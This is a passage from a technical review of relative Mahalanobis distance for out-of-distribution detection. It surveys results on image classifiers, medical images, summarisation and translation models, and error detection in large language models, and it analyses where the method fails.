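RMD improved on plain MD by an average of 16 points, which is strong independent support for the subtraction. The gain was far larger than Ren and colleagues had found on CIFAR, mostly because plain MD did worse. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MD scored about 20 points lower than in Ren and colleagues' Wide ResNet, while RMD scored only about three points lower. Plain MD seems to depend much more on the particular network than RMD does.

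RMD still performed slightly worse than the nearest-neighbour detector on average, but that detector has to compare each input with stored training examples, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo and colleagues adjust the covariance matrix Σ for each new input. They take r, the part of the input's feature vector that lies along the directions of smallest variance, and subtract rrᵀ from Σ before inverting it. They intend this to shrink the variance in the input's direction and so make the distance more sensitive there.

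The algebra in their own proof suggests a different reading. Write p = rᵀΣ⁻¹r and g = (z − μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹r. The squared distance after the adjustment is

MDₖ(z) − g² / (p − 1).

If p is below 1, the adjustment raises the distance, as intended. But Guo and colleagues report that p is well above 1 in the ImageNet networks they measured, where the adjustment lowers the distance. If the class mean has almost no component along the small-variance directions, g and the contribution of those directions to MD are both about equal to p. With p = 200, those directions contribute 200 and the adjustment subtracts 200²/199, or about 201, which cancels nearly all of their contribution.

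If the class mean does have a sizeable component there, the adjustment cancels only the part of the deviation along r. In either case, the adjustment resembles RMD because it subtracts an amount that varies from input to input. RMD may therefore have already removed most of the same noise, which would explain why the adjustment raised plain MD by 11 points on average but RMD by less than one. RMD's false-positive rate improved more clearly, from 50.0% to 44.9%.

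Guo and colleagues use plain MD in their main experiments, on other CIFAR networks and on ImageNet, so these experiments do not show how well RMD would work there. Their timings confirm that computing a distance takes little time compared with running the network. Computing the features of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 218.4 seconds, and computing MD as well brought the total to 221.5 seconds.

### Medical images

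In medical imaging, a detector should catch many kinds of input, from images of unknown diseases to images from unfamiliar scanners. The evidence below is from plain MD and bears on RMD only indirectly.

The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that detectors based on MD tend to do well on contextual shifts, where the images come from outside the setting the network was built for, but poorly on semantic shifts, where the content belongs to a new class. In one comparison it describes, MD was much worse at detecting new classes in chest X-rays than in natural images. MD's performance differs similarly between far-OOD and near-OOD inputs on CIFAR, so the failure that RMD addresses probably occurs in medical imaging too.

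Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added synthetic artefacts to medical images and measured MD at different depths of the network. The best layer for detection depended on the type of artefact, so no single layer or combination of layers was best for all of them. RMD usually uses only the last layer's features, so it would miss anything detectable only in earlier layers.

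The small number of classes may be a greater obstacle. Each of the three benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD* has few classes, so RMD with a pooled reference can keep only a handful of directions.

| Training task | Classes | Examples of near-OOD inputs | Directions RMD can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples: dividing cells, lookalikes, background | 3 | Other cancers, some from dogs | 2 |
| Surgical video: which instrument is visible | 11 | Different instruments and operations | 10 |
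| Brain MRI: healthy or Alzheimer's disease | 2 | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | 1 |

In the brain benchmark, RMD with a pooled reference would respond to a tumour only if the tumour shifted the scan's features along the one direction that separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease. Plain MD could also respond to other changes in the features. A separate reference set would avoid this limit.

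CIFAR results are a poor guide to performance on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* compared 24 post-hoc detectors and found that the best ones on natural images were often not the best on medical ones. The benchmark also counts a change of scanner or the presence of surgical smoke as out-of-distribution, even though the classes stay the same. Such changes may well shift features along directions that all the classes share, which RMD removes.

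### A reduced-rank distance for pre-trained networks

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, address the same problem as RMD in pre-trained networks, but by leaving directions out instead of subtracting a second distance. ReMaD is a version of plain MD. It keeps the directions of largest within-class variance and drops the rest, as the partial Mahalanobis distance of Kamoi and Kobayashi does. What it adds is a rule for how many to keep that uses only the training data:

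1. Sort the eigenvectors of Σ by variance and keep the fewest that together hold 95% of the total.
2. Compare the smallest variance among them with the largest.
3. If the smallest is less than 1% of the largest, add further directions until they hold 99% of the total. Otherwise stop at 95%.

This removes the main practical objection to the partial distance, that its best result on CIFAR-100 had depended on a search over the OOD test data. It does not show whether the rule finds a good number of directions.

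Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested relative Mahalanobis distance on three pre-trained CLIP-type networks without fine-tuning them. They used the OpenOOD test sets and the tissue samples from *OpenMIBOOD*. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three networks.

| Training set | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, ReMaD | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, ReMaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
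| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 92.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 86.3% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Tissue samples | 85.6% | 86.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

ReMaD had a higher near-OOD AUROC than plain MD with every network and training set, but the gains were a point or less except on ImageNet. The largest gain was on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the opposite with house numbers, where the small-variance directions contributed most to detection.

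Bolluyt and Comaniciu compared ReMaD with plain MD and Euclidean distance but not with RMD. Ren and colleagues' earlier results with CLIP don't show how RMD would have compared. In their tests, the subtraction added about eight points for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100, but plain MD had scored only 83.57% and 71.40%. In Bolluyt and Comaniciu's tests, which also include Tiny ImageNet among the OOD sets, plain MD with OpenAI's CLIP already scored 91.4% and 85.9%, so RMD may have less room to improve on it.

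The tissue samples would be a good place to compare ReMaD with RMD. Matching images to written class names with the pre-trained networks gave an accuracy of 22% to 31%, no better than guessing among three classes. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean by ReMaD raised this to between 81% and 84%, so the features contained information that distinguishes the classes. ReMaD keeps the directions in which the cells vary most, whether or not they separate the classes. RMD with a pooled reference would keep only two directions, chosen to separate the three classes, and would have to detect other cancers from those alone.

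## A separate reference set for language models

A pooled reference requires class labels, and the training data for summarisation or translation have none. Treating each word that a language model writes as a classification, with the vocabulary as the classes, would label only single words, whereas a detector has to judge a whole article or sentence. Ren, Luo and colleagues instead fitted the reference to a large collection of web text.

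### Feature vectors for inputs and outputs

They worked with encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the input and computes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The decoder writes the output one token at a time and computes a vector for each. To make texts of different lengths comparable, they averaged the vectors of the last encoder layer into one feature vector for the input, and those of the last decoder layer into one for the output.

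Ren, Luo and colleagues computed RMD for both models. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, which writes summaries, on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with short summaries. They trained the other model, which translates English into French, on data from the 2015 WMT workshop on machine translation.

1. Run the training inputs through the encoder and fit a Gaussian to their feature vectors.
2. Do the same with a broad set of web text to get the reference Gaussian.
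3. For a new input, subtract the distance to the reference from the distance to the training Gaussian. This is the input RMD.
4. For the output RMD, fit one Gaussian to the human-written outputs in the training data and a reference Gaussian to the outputs that the model itself writes for the web text.

The reference for summarisation was 10,000 documents from C4, a large English web crawl, used alongside 10,000 articles from XSum. The translation model works on single sentences, so its reference was ParaCrawl, a web crawl of paired sentences, with 100,000 examples on each side.

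Ren, Luo and colleagues give two reasons for using the model's own outputs in step 4. Web pages don't come with reference summaries, and flaws in the model's outputs for unfamiliar text may make them differ more from human-written summaries. As a result, the two output Gaussians differ in who wrote the text as well as in its subject. Every test output comes from the model, so even summaries of BBC articles may look somewhat like the reference set, which is another reason not to use zero as the threshold.

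### Detection in summarisation

Perplexity is the obvious alternative to a distance, as maximum softmax probability is for classifiers. It is low when a language model gives high probability to the words it writes. Ren, Luo and colleagues compared it with MD and RMD on two near-OOD sets of news from other publishers and three far-OOD sets of informal stories and conversations. They checked this grouping by counting the word sequences that each set shares with XSum. The table shows AUROCs.

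| Score | CNN/DailyMail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit stories (far) | Forum threads (far) | Chat dialogues (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Input MD | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Input RMD | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Output MD | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Output RMD | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

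Perplexity was worse than chance at detecting CNN/DailyMail articles as out-of-distribution, because it was lower on average for these articles than for the BBC articles the model had trained on. Averaging the perplexity over ten random variations of the network raised the AUROC only to 49.7%.

The subtraction helped most with near-OOD inputs, as it did in classifiers. It added almost 18 points to the input score on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.4 points on the chat dialogues, where plain MD already scored close to the maximum. It also added little to the output score, because plain MD on outputs already reached 94.4% on CNN/DailyMail.

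Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest that outputs are so informative here because failed summaries look very different from real ones. For a CNN/DailyMail story about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police, their model produced the summary "All images are copyrighted." A reader would recognise this as a failure without seeing the article.

RMD did not score highest on every dataset. A nearest-neighbour detector on the input features reached 88.7% on CNN/DailyMail, six points above input RMD, but only 74.3% on Newsroom. The detector's settings came from earlier work on images, so better ones may exist for text.

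Removing each sentence in turn and recomputing the score also shows which parts of a text make its score high. In an article that contained stray tweets with emojis, the tweets raised the score and the main text lowered it.

### Detection in translation and the legal texts

For translation, the OOD inputs were news and reader discussions from other WMT test sets, five specialised collections, and noisy comments from Reddit. The table gives the AUROCs of the input scores. Its last column shows RMD with a different reference set, C4 split into sentences.

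| Test set | MD | RMD, ParaCrawl | RMD, C4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 53.4% | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| News discussions, development set | 67.1% | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| News discussions, test set | 67.0% | 86.3% | 91.1% |
| Law | 51.1% | 38.9% | 26.9% |
| Medical | 70.4% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| Koran | 73.7% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| IT | 82.8% | 95.9% | 92.4% |
| Subtitles | 90.0% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
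| Reddit comments | 66.8% | 94.3% | 95.3% |

With ParaCrawl as the reference, RMD improved on MD by 7 to 28 points on eight of the nine sets. On the ninth, the legal texts, it scored 12 points lower than MD and fell below chance, rating a random legal sentence as more in-distribution than a random in-distribution sentence in about 61% of pairs.

Ren, Luo and colleagues attribute the low scores to word overlap. In samples of equal size, 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source. For sequences of up to four words, the legal texts had the second-highest overlap, after the held-out sentences.

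This explains why no score detected the legal texts as OOD, but not why the subtraction made the result worse. Plain MD ranked legal and in-distribution sentences about equally, so the worse result must come from the reference distance. The legal sentences are probably further from web text than ordinary training sentences are, and subtracting a larger distance gives a lower score. If so, their lower RMD scores make them look especially typical of the training data.

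A translation service may be right to accept the legal texts, since the model translated them better than any other set. They averaged 0.781 on BLEURT, a trained measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences. They still count as missed OOD inputs in the AUROC because the benchmark defines OOD by source.

### Exchanging one web corpus for another

Ren, Luo and colleagues conclude from the comparison with C4 sentences that their method is robust to the choice of reference. This holds on average over the nine sets, where input RMD has a mean AUROC of 84.3% with ParaCrawl and 84.0% with C4. With either reference, it beats plain MD everywhere except on the legal texts.

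Individual results change more. The legal texts lose another 12 points, while the news discussions gain about five. Ren, Luo and colleagues write that both references rank the datasets in the same order, but the order differs slightly in their figures. IT texts drop from second place to fourth, and the medical texts swap places with the 2014 news.

A larger limitation is that both references are large, general crawls of the web. The test therefore shows that one such crawl can replace another, but not what happens with a small reference, a specialised one or one in another language. These references are the most likely to be too narrow in some direction, which can make remote inputs look familiar.

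### RMD and a linear classifier

One could simply train a classifier to distinguish the training-domain examples from the web examples. Ren, Luo and colleagues did this with logistic regression on the same feature vectors and worked out how the classifier relates to RMD.

RMD is a log-ratio of two Gaussian densities, up to a factor and a constant. If the two sets are equally large and each follows a Gaussian, the log-odds that an input z came from the reference are therefore ½ RMD(z) plus a constant. Multiplying out the two distances gives

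RMD(z) = zᵀ(Σ⁻¹ − Σ_ref⁻¹)z − 2(μᵀΣ⁻¹ − μ_refᵀΣ_ref⁻¹)z + constant.

If the two covariance matrices are equal, the quadratic term vanishes and the linear terms combine:

RMD(z) = 2(μ_ref − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant.

The log-odds are then wᵀz + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_ref − μ). Logistic regression has the same form, but it fits w and b directly to best separate the two sets, without estimating a mean or a covariance. With 512 features, as in the translation model, logistic regression has 513 numbers to fit, while the two Gaussians have about 264,000.

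The quadratic term matters for inputs that resemble neither set. Suppose there is one feature, with training mean 0, reference mean 3 and a variance of 1 for both. Then RMD is 6z − 9, and an input at −10 scores −69. This score marks the input as extremely familiar, even though it is ten standard deviations from the training mean, because it lies on the side away from the reference. If the reference has a variance of 9 instead, the same input scores 100 − 169/9, about 81, and a detector would flag it.

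None of the test sets exposed this weakness. The classifier detected OOD inputs better than RMD on four of the five summarisation sets and six of the nine translation sets. The largest difference was on CNN/DailyMail.

| | Input RMD | Input classifier | Output RMD | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CNN/DailyMail | 82.8% | 99.7% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| AUROC, Newsroom | 93.0% | 95.9% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
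| AUROC, chat dialogues | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.336 | 0.233 | 0.385 | 0.213 |

However, RMD was better at showing how unfamiliar a text is. Its scores for near-OOD news fell between its scores for BBC articles and conversations, while the classifier's scores for news and conversations largely overlapped. The input classifier also separated CNN/DailyMail from the BBC articles more easily than it separated Newsroom, even though CNN/DailyMail shares more word sequences with them. It may rely on an incidental feature, such as formatting, that sets the BBC articles apart from nearly everything else. Such a feature is enough to decide whether a text is OOD but contains little information about how unfamiliar the text is.

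The last row of the table shows why degree matters. It gives the Kendall correlation between low scores and high human ratings of the summaries. This measure compares how two rankings order every pair of examples. It is 1 if they agree on all pairs, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

### Unfamiliar text and bad output

The familiarity of an input doesn't determine the quality of the output. To measure how closely RMD tracks quality, Ren, Luo and colleagues took 100 summaries from each of four datasets and had three crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5. The table shows the Kendall correlations within each dataset and over all 400 summaries, with signs chosen so that a positive value means the score works as intended.

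| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Entailment model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

With 100 examples, chance produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction, so input RMD is almost useless for predicting which summaries of BBC articles are good. The same holds within the other datasets, with a possible exception for the chat dialogues. Input RMD's correlation of 0.336 over all 400 summaries therefore comes almost entirely from differences between datasets. The model wrote better summaries for BBC articles than for CNN/DailyMail, and worse ones for Reddit stories and chats, and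 input RMD ranks the datasets in the same order.

Besides separating datasets, output RMD can help predict the quality of a model's output. It doesn't help on the BBC articles, but its correlation with quality rises as the text becomes less familiar, while perplexity's falls, so the two complement each other. Ren, Luo and colleagues relate this to two kinds of uncertainty, with perplexity reflecting ambiguity in the text and distance reflecting a lack of training data.

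The combined score is the sum of the two scores' percentile ranks, which put them on the same scale. It reached 0.415 over all summaries, which would mean about 71% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. A linear regression on perplexity and both RMD scores did about as well, at 0.422.

The entailment model in the last row is a separate network that judges whether a summary follows from the article. Its output was the best single score on the BBC articles, at 0.337, but using it requires running a second model. For familiar inputs the combined score was no better than perplexity alone, so it helps only when some inputs are unfamiliar.

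In translation, RMD was less strongly correlated with quality. Across all datasets, RMD computed on inputs had a correlation of 0.195 with BLEURT, compared with 0.286 for perplexity. Adding the ranks of the two again gave a higher correlation than either alone, at 0.361. This was also higher than the 0.336 for COMET, a quality estimator trained on human judgements.

### Selective generation

Such a score is useful in practice for selective generation, in which the system shows an output only if the score predicts good quality. Suppose five summaries have quality 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 0.58. Withholding the two worst raises the average to 0.8, while withholding two at random leaves it at 0.58 on average. Plotting the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld shows how well a score ranks outputs by quality.

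For summaries, combining perplexity with output RMD gave the highest quality for almost any share of outputs withheld. The combination removed summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and kept nearly all the CNN/DailyMail and BBC summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total. The benefit over the whole range was modest. The curve of quality against share withheld had an average height of 0.478 for the combination, 0.474 for output RMD and 0.458 for perplexity.

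For translation, RMD alone was better than perplexity only if the system withheld more than about 65% of its outputs, which few services would accept. The combined score first removed the Koran, the subtitles and the Reddit comments, which were translated poorly, and removed the legal texts last.

Filtering by unfamiliarity alone can fail to improve translation quality or even lower it. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) filtered translations with plain MD, using a threshold that rejected 20% of in-distribution sentences. One group of tests used OOD sentences in a language the model hadn't learned, such as Catalan for a Spanish model, and the other used medical or parliamentary sentences in the right language. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

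| | Different language | Different subject |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, in-distribution | 60.5 | 46.9 |
| BLEU, OOD | 18.3 | 43.3 |
| OOD sentences removed | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Change in overall BLEU | +5.2 | −0.7 |

MD removed about the same share of OOD sentences in both groups. This helped when the model could not translate them, but it discarded good translations when the model translated OOD sentences almost as well as familiar ones.

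### Several clusters and one Gaussian

Darrin and colleagues also object to the distance itself, because fitting a single Gaussian to text features assumes that the features form one cluster. For classifiers, a Gaussian can be fitted to each class, but text generation has no classes to separate the clusters. Two-dimensional plots of translation models' encoder features showed several clusters.

A small example shows how this can mislead both MD and RMD. Let the training features form two equal clusters at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has mean 0 and variance 26. An input at 0 is five standard deviations from either cluster, but its MD is 0. If the reference has mean 0 and variance 100, the RMD of this input is also 0, while a training input at 5 scores

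25/26 − 25/100 = 0.71.

The unfamiliar input looks more familiar than a typical training input, and subtracting the reference has not changed that.

Darrin and colleagues avoid the assumption by using the model's output probabilities instead of its features. For every word it generates, a language model computes a probability for each word in its vocabulary. One version of their detector measures how far these probabilities are from uniform. Another averages them over the output and finds the most similar average among a set of training examples, so the examples can form any number of clusters. Neither version requires access to the model's internals.

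| Kind of shift | MD | Distance from uniform | Most similar training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different language | 92% | 95% | 88% |
| Different subject | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| Different kind of dialogue | 84% | 79% | 86% |

At least one version beat plain MD in each test, but these AUROCs don't show that the clusters are the cause, since the detectors also use different information. Darrin and colleagues also didn't test RMD. Plain MD was also weak in the translation tests of Ren, Luo and colleagues, and the subtraction raised it by 7 to 28 points on all but one set, with a single Gaussian for each of the two distances. The shape of the distribution was therefore probably not the main problem there. If web text has some of the same clusters as the training data, the subtraction may also cancel part of the misfit.

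A more direct reply would be to find the clusters and use them as classes. In the example, an input at 0 would then have an MD of 25 to the nearest cluster. The pooled training data would again be a usable reference, giving this input an RMD of 25, compared with −0.96 for a training input at a cluster's centre. This would work only if the clusters are stable and each has enough examples to estimate its mean.

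### Errors in large language models

Ren, Luo and colleagues expected their method to carry over to decoder-only models, which use the same network to read and write and are behind most chatbots. But a general-purpose model has no narrow training domain, and a web crawl such as C4 resembles much of its training data, so the training and reference sets are no longer clearly different. With these models, researchers also mostly want to know whether an answer is wrong, and rarely whether a question is unfamiliar.

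Many of these tests use the same software library, LM-Polygraph. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.relative_mahalanobis_distance* credits the method to Ren, Luo and colleagues and follows their definition, representing each text by one average vector and fitting a reference Gaussian to a background dataset. By default it uses decoder features, so it corresponds to the output RMD.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested this version on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured selective generation by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is the improvement in quality over random withholding, as a share of the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. On most of eleven datasets, both MD and RMD had a PRR close to zero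 or below it, meaning they did about as well as random withholding or worse. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but even there the probability of the whole answer worked better.

A later comparison reached the same verdict on other tasks. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on hallucinations, which are statements without support in the supplied text or in what the model should know. They used three models and four tasks:

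- keeping to a supplied text
- answering short factual questions
- writing long factual answers
- declining questions about things that do not exist

RMD was among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and so was MD.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer may not be unusual in feature space, because the same model writes both true and false statements. An invented date in a fluent biography is one example. Averaging the token vectors makes such errors even harder to detect. If an answer has 200 tokens and the error affects two of them, the other 198 vectors dominate the average.

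The result could also have narrower causes. Agnimo and colleagues mention the choice of layer, reference text and dimensionality reduction. They fitted the distances on 1,000 queries per task, but Llama 2 7B's feature vectors have 4,096 entries. A covariance matrix fitted to one vector per query therefore can't have full rank, and the scores depend on how the software handles directions with no variance. The models were also old by 2026, because the task with human labels covers only answers from a fixed set of earlier models. These points limit what the ranking shows about RMD in general, but RMD's poor results in both studies make it a bad default for finding errors.

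Neither study tested whether RMD detects unfamiliar prompts, which was its original purpose. The closest evidence is for plain MD. Darrin and colleagues had BLOOMZ, a multilingual model not specifically trained on German, translate sentences into English, and treated German as the OOD language. MD had an AUROC of 66%, compared with 71% for their search for the most similar training example.

### Distances for single tokens

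Vazhentsev and colleagues got much better results by changing both what they measured and what they compared it with. Their method has four steps.

1. Let the model answer a set of training prompts, and keep the tokens of answers that are correct or good enough.
2. In each layer of the network, fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of these tokens. Fit a reference Gaussian to the tokens that the model writes in response to a background dataset.
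3. For a new answer, compute the RMD of every token and average the results, which gives one score per layer.
4. Predict the quality of the answer from these scores with a linear regression, trained on answers that the Gaussians had not used.

Averaging the tokens' distances is different from measuring the distance of their average vector, because two tokens that deviate in opposite directions can cancel in the average vector, while their distances add up.

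Choosing only good answers in step 1 was essential. Without this choice, the PRR was 0.2 to 0.3 lower on two of the datasets. The training Gaussian now represents tokens from good answers rather than everything familiar to the model, so the distance partly measures correctness. Middle layers mostly worked better than the last layer, which earlier versions of the score had used.

The table gives the PRR for Llama on six of the eleven datasets. "Answer probability" is the probability of the whole answer, and the last column gives results for the regression on RMD with this probability added.

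| Dataset | Answer probability | Token MD | Token RMD | Token RMD and answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | −0.343 | 0.189 | 0.389 | 0.372 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.230 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.385 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.587 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
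| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.623 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Across all datasets and quality measures, the regression on RMD beat the one on MD in 12 of 16 comparisons, so the reference set still helps, with exceptions such as MMLU. But when the regression also included the answer probability, the two versions had almost the same average rank.

Token RMD alone performed much worse than the answer probability on trivia, where an error is often a single wrong name. It did far better on summaries and mathematics. The combination adds 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers and compare them add 315% or more.

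These scores depend on having labelled answers to similar questions. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined regression on every dataset except the one being tested, its PRR on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below that of the answer probability. On MMLU it fell from 0.816 to 0.681, still above that of the answer probability. A different way of combining RMD with the answer probability was less affected and had the best average rank in this test. This test is closer to practice than the table above, because nobody who deploys a chatbot can label examples of every kind of question in advance.

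Under the likelihood-ratio argument, a detector meant to find errors should use wrong answers as its reference, and web text is a poor substitute for them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. It fits one Gaussian to the features of tokens from correct answers and another to those from incorrect answers, then computes the distance to each. It doesn't subtract one distance from the other, but gives both, along with the language model's own confidence, to a small model trained to predict whether the answer is right. Like RMD, the method compares two Gaussians, but it requires examples of the errors it is meant to find, while a reference made from web text can be built without them.

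## Inputs that relative Mahalanobis distance misses, and features that are not Gaussian

With a pooled reference, RMD ignores every direction in which the class means are equal. This removes noise, but it also makes RMD miss inputs that are unusual only in those directions.

### A shift along a shared direction

The simulation by Ren and colleagues, with two classes and 1,024 features, gives a simple example. Take an ordinary in-distribution point and move it 20 standard deviations along the second feature, which has the same distribution in both classes. If the point started e standard deviations from the mean, its MD rises by

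(20 + e)² − e² = 400 + 40e,

or 400 on average. In-distribution distances in this simulation have a standard deviation of about 45, so a typical point ends up almost nine standard deviations above the average, and MD detects it easily. But MD₀ rises by exactly the same amount, so RMD does not change. No threshold on RMD can reject the moved point without also rejecting the ordinary point it started from. (With class means estimated from the training set, RMD would typically change by a few hundredths, which is no help.)

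The shift can also be small in every direction. Moving a point by 0.6 standard deviations along each of the 1,023 shared features raises MD by 0.36 × 1,023, or about 368, on average, while RMD again stays the same.

Real far-OOD inputs are rarely this extreme, because they usually differ from the training data in some discriminative features as well. On CIFAR-10, RMD keeps at most nine directions, yet it reached an average far-OOD AUROC of 92.2% on the OpenOOD benchmark. How much the cancellation weakens detection depends on how much of the evidence that an input is OOD lies in the shared directions, and this varies between networks.

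### Near-OOD gains and far-OOD losses on ImageNet

Müller and Hein computed both distances for 44 public image networks, with ImageNet as the training set and five OOD sets from OpenOOD. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which contains images from categories similar to ImageNet's, and NINCO, a smaller set with images of ImageNet classes removed. The far-OOD sets contain nature photographs, textures and varied photographs from the web. The table shows FPR95, so lower is better.

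| Network | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, RMD | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 64.6% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% | 62.8% | 27.7% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 71.3% | 60.6% | 26.5% | 45.9% |
| Mean of all 44 networks | 62.5% | 58.8% | 29.1% | 30.5% |

For the three ResNets, the subtraction lowered the near-OOD error by 10 to 11 points and raised the far-OOD error by 19 to 29 points. Over all five sets, ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 49.5% with MD and 62.5% with RMD.

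This trade-off was weaker in most other networks. RMD had a lower FPR95 than MD on NINCO for 38 of the 44 networks, and on the far-OOD sets for 24 of them. Without the three ResNets, the mean far-OOD results of the two scores would be about equal.

The ResNets may stand out because more of their feature directions cancel in RMD. They have 2,048 features, and the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can differ along at most 999 directions, so at least 1,049 directions cancel. A vision transformer with 768 features may have no direction that cancels exactly. If far-OOD images shift a ResNet's features mainly along the cancelled directions, RMD would miss images that MD detects.

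This is a hypothesis that Müller and Hein did not test, and some of their results show that the number of cancelled directions cannot be the whole explanation. ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network with 1,536 features, has at least 537 directions that cancel, but its far-OOD FPR95 was 27.9% with MD and 27.4% with RMD. For a vision transformer with 768 features, FPR95 rose from 13.0% with MD to 19.1% with RMD, even though it may have no directions that cancel. It also matters what the cancelled directions contain and how RMD reweights the others.

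### Feature vectors of very different lengths

MD assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. The subtraction in relative MD was not designed to correct for violations of these assumptions. Müller and Hein suspected that such violations explain why MD works well in some networks and badly in others that classify just as accurately.

Of two vision transformers pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the more accurate one was worse at detecting out-of-distribution images from NINCO with plain MD. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly and had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. A ViT-B trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, classified 84.5% correctly and had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

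The main difference they found was in the lengths of the feature vectors. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared length of a feature vector averages

tr Σ + ‖μ‖²,

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. With many features, the actual lengths stay close to this average. If there are 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length is about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7, or 2%. The spread is wider if a few directions hold most of the variance, so Müller and Hein also drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B. The artificial lengths varied little. The real ones varied far more, both between classes and within them.

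Two further checks tested the assumptions more directly, the first with quantile plots. Müller and Hein subtracted each class's mean from its training features, divided by the standard deviation along a chosen direction, and plotted the sorted values against those expected from a standard Gaussian. Gaussian data would give a straight line. The transformers SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, while the augreg transformer stayed close to the line.

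The other check measured how far the covariance Σₖ of each class departs from the shared Σ. They defined

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σₖ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

and averaged (uᵀAu)² over all directions u of length one. The result is

(2 tr(A²) + (tr A)²) / (D(D + 2)),

which they then averaged over the classes. It is zero if every class has the covariance Σ. If a class had 1 + a times the shared variance in every direction, its value would be a², so a value of 0.26 is equivalent to variances that are wrong by about 51% everywhere.

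| Network | Deviation, original features | Deviation, features scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B, CLIP pre-training | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Sampling error cannot account for these values. If the classes were Gaussian with identical covariances, estimating each covariance from n images would produce a deviation of about 2/n, or 0.0016 for ImageNet's roughly 1,280 images per class. Even the augreg transformer's deviation is well above that, so its features don't satisfy the assumptions, though they fit them better than the other models' features do.

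### Why short feature vectors look familiar

In SwinV2-B, the MD rose with the length of the feature vector for both in-distribution and OOD images, so OOD images with short feature vectors were mistaken for in-distribution ones.

The effect follows from the formula for MD. Write an input's feature vector as μₖ + e, where the deviation e has an MD of D, the average for training examples. Now multiply the whole vector by α. Its deviation from the class mean becomes (α − 1)μₖ + αe, so on average

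MD = (1 − α)² m² + α² D,

where m² is the MD of the origin from the class mean. Suppose that D is 1,024 and the origin lies 20 standard deviations from the class mean, so m² is 400.

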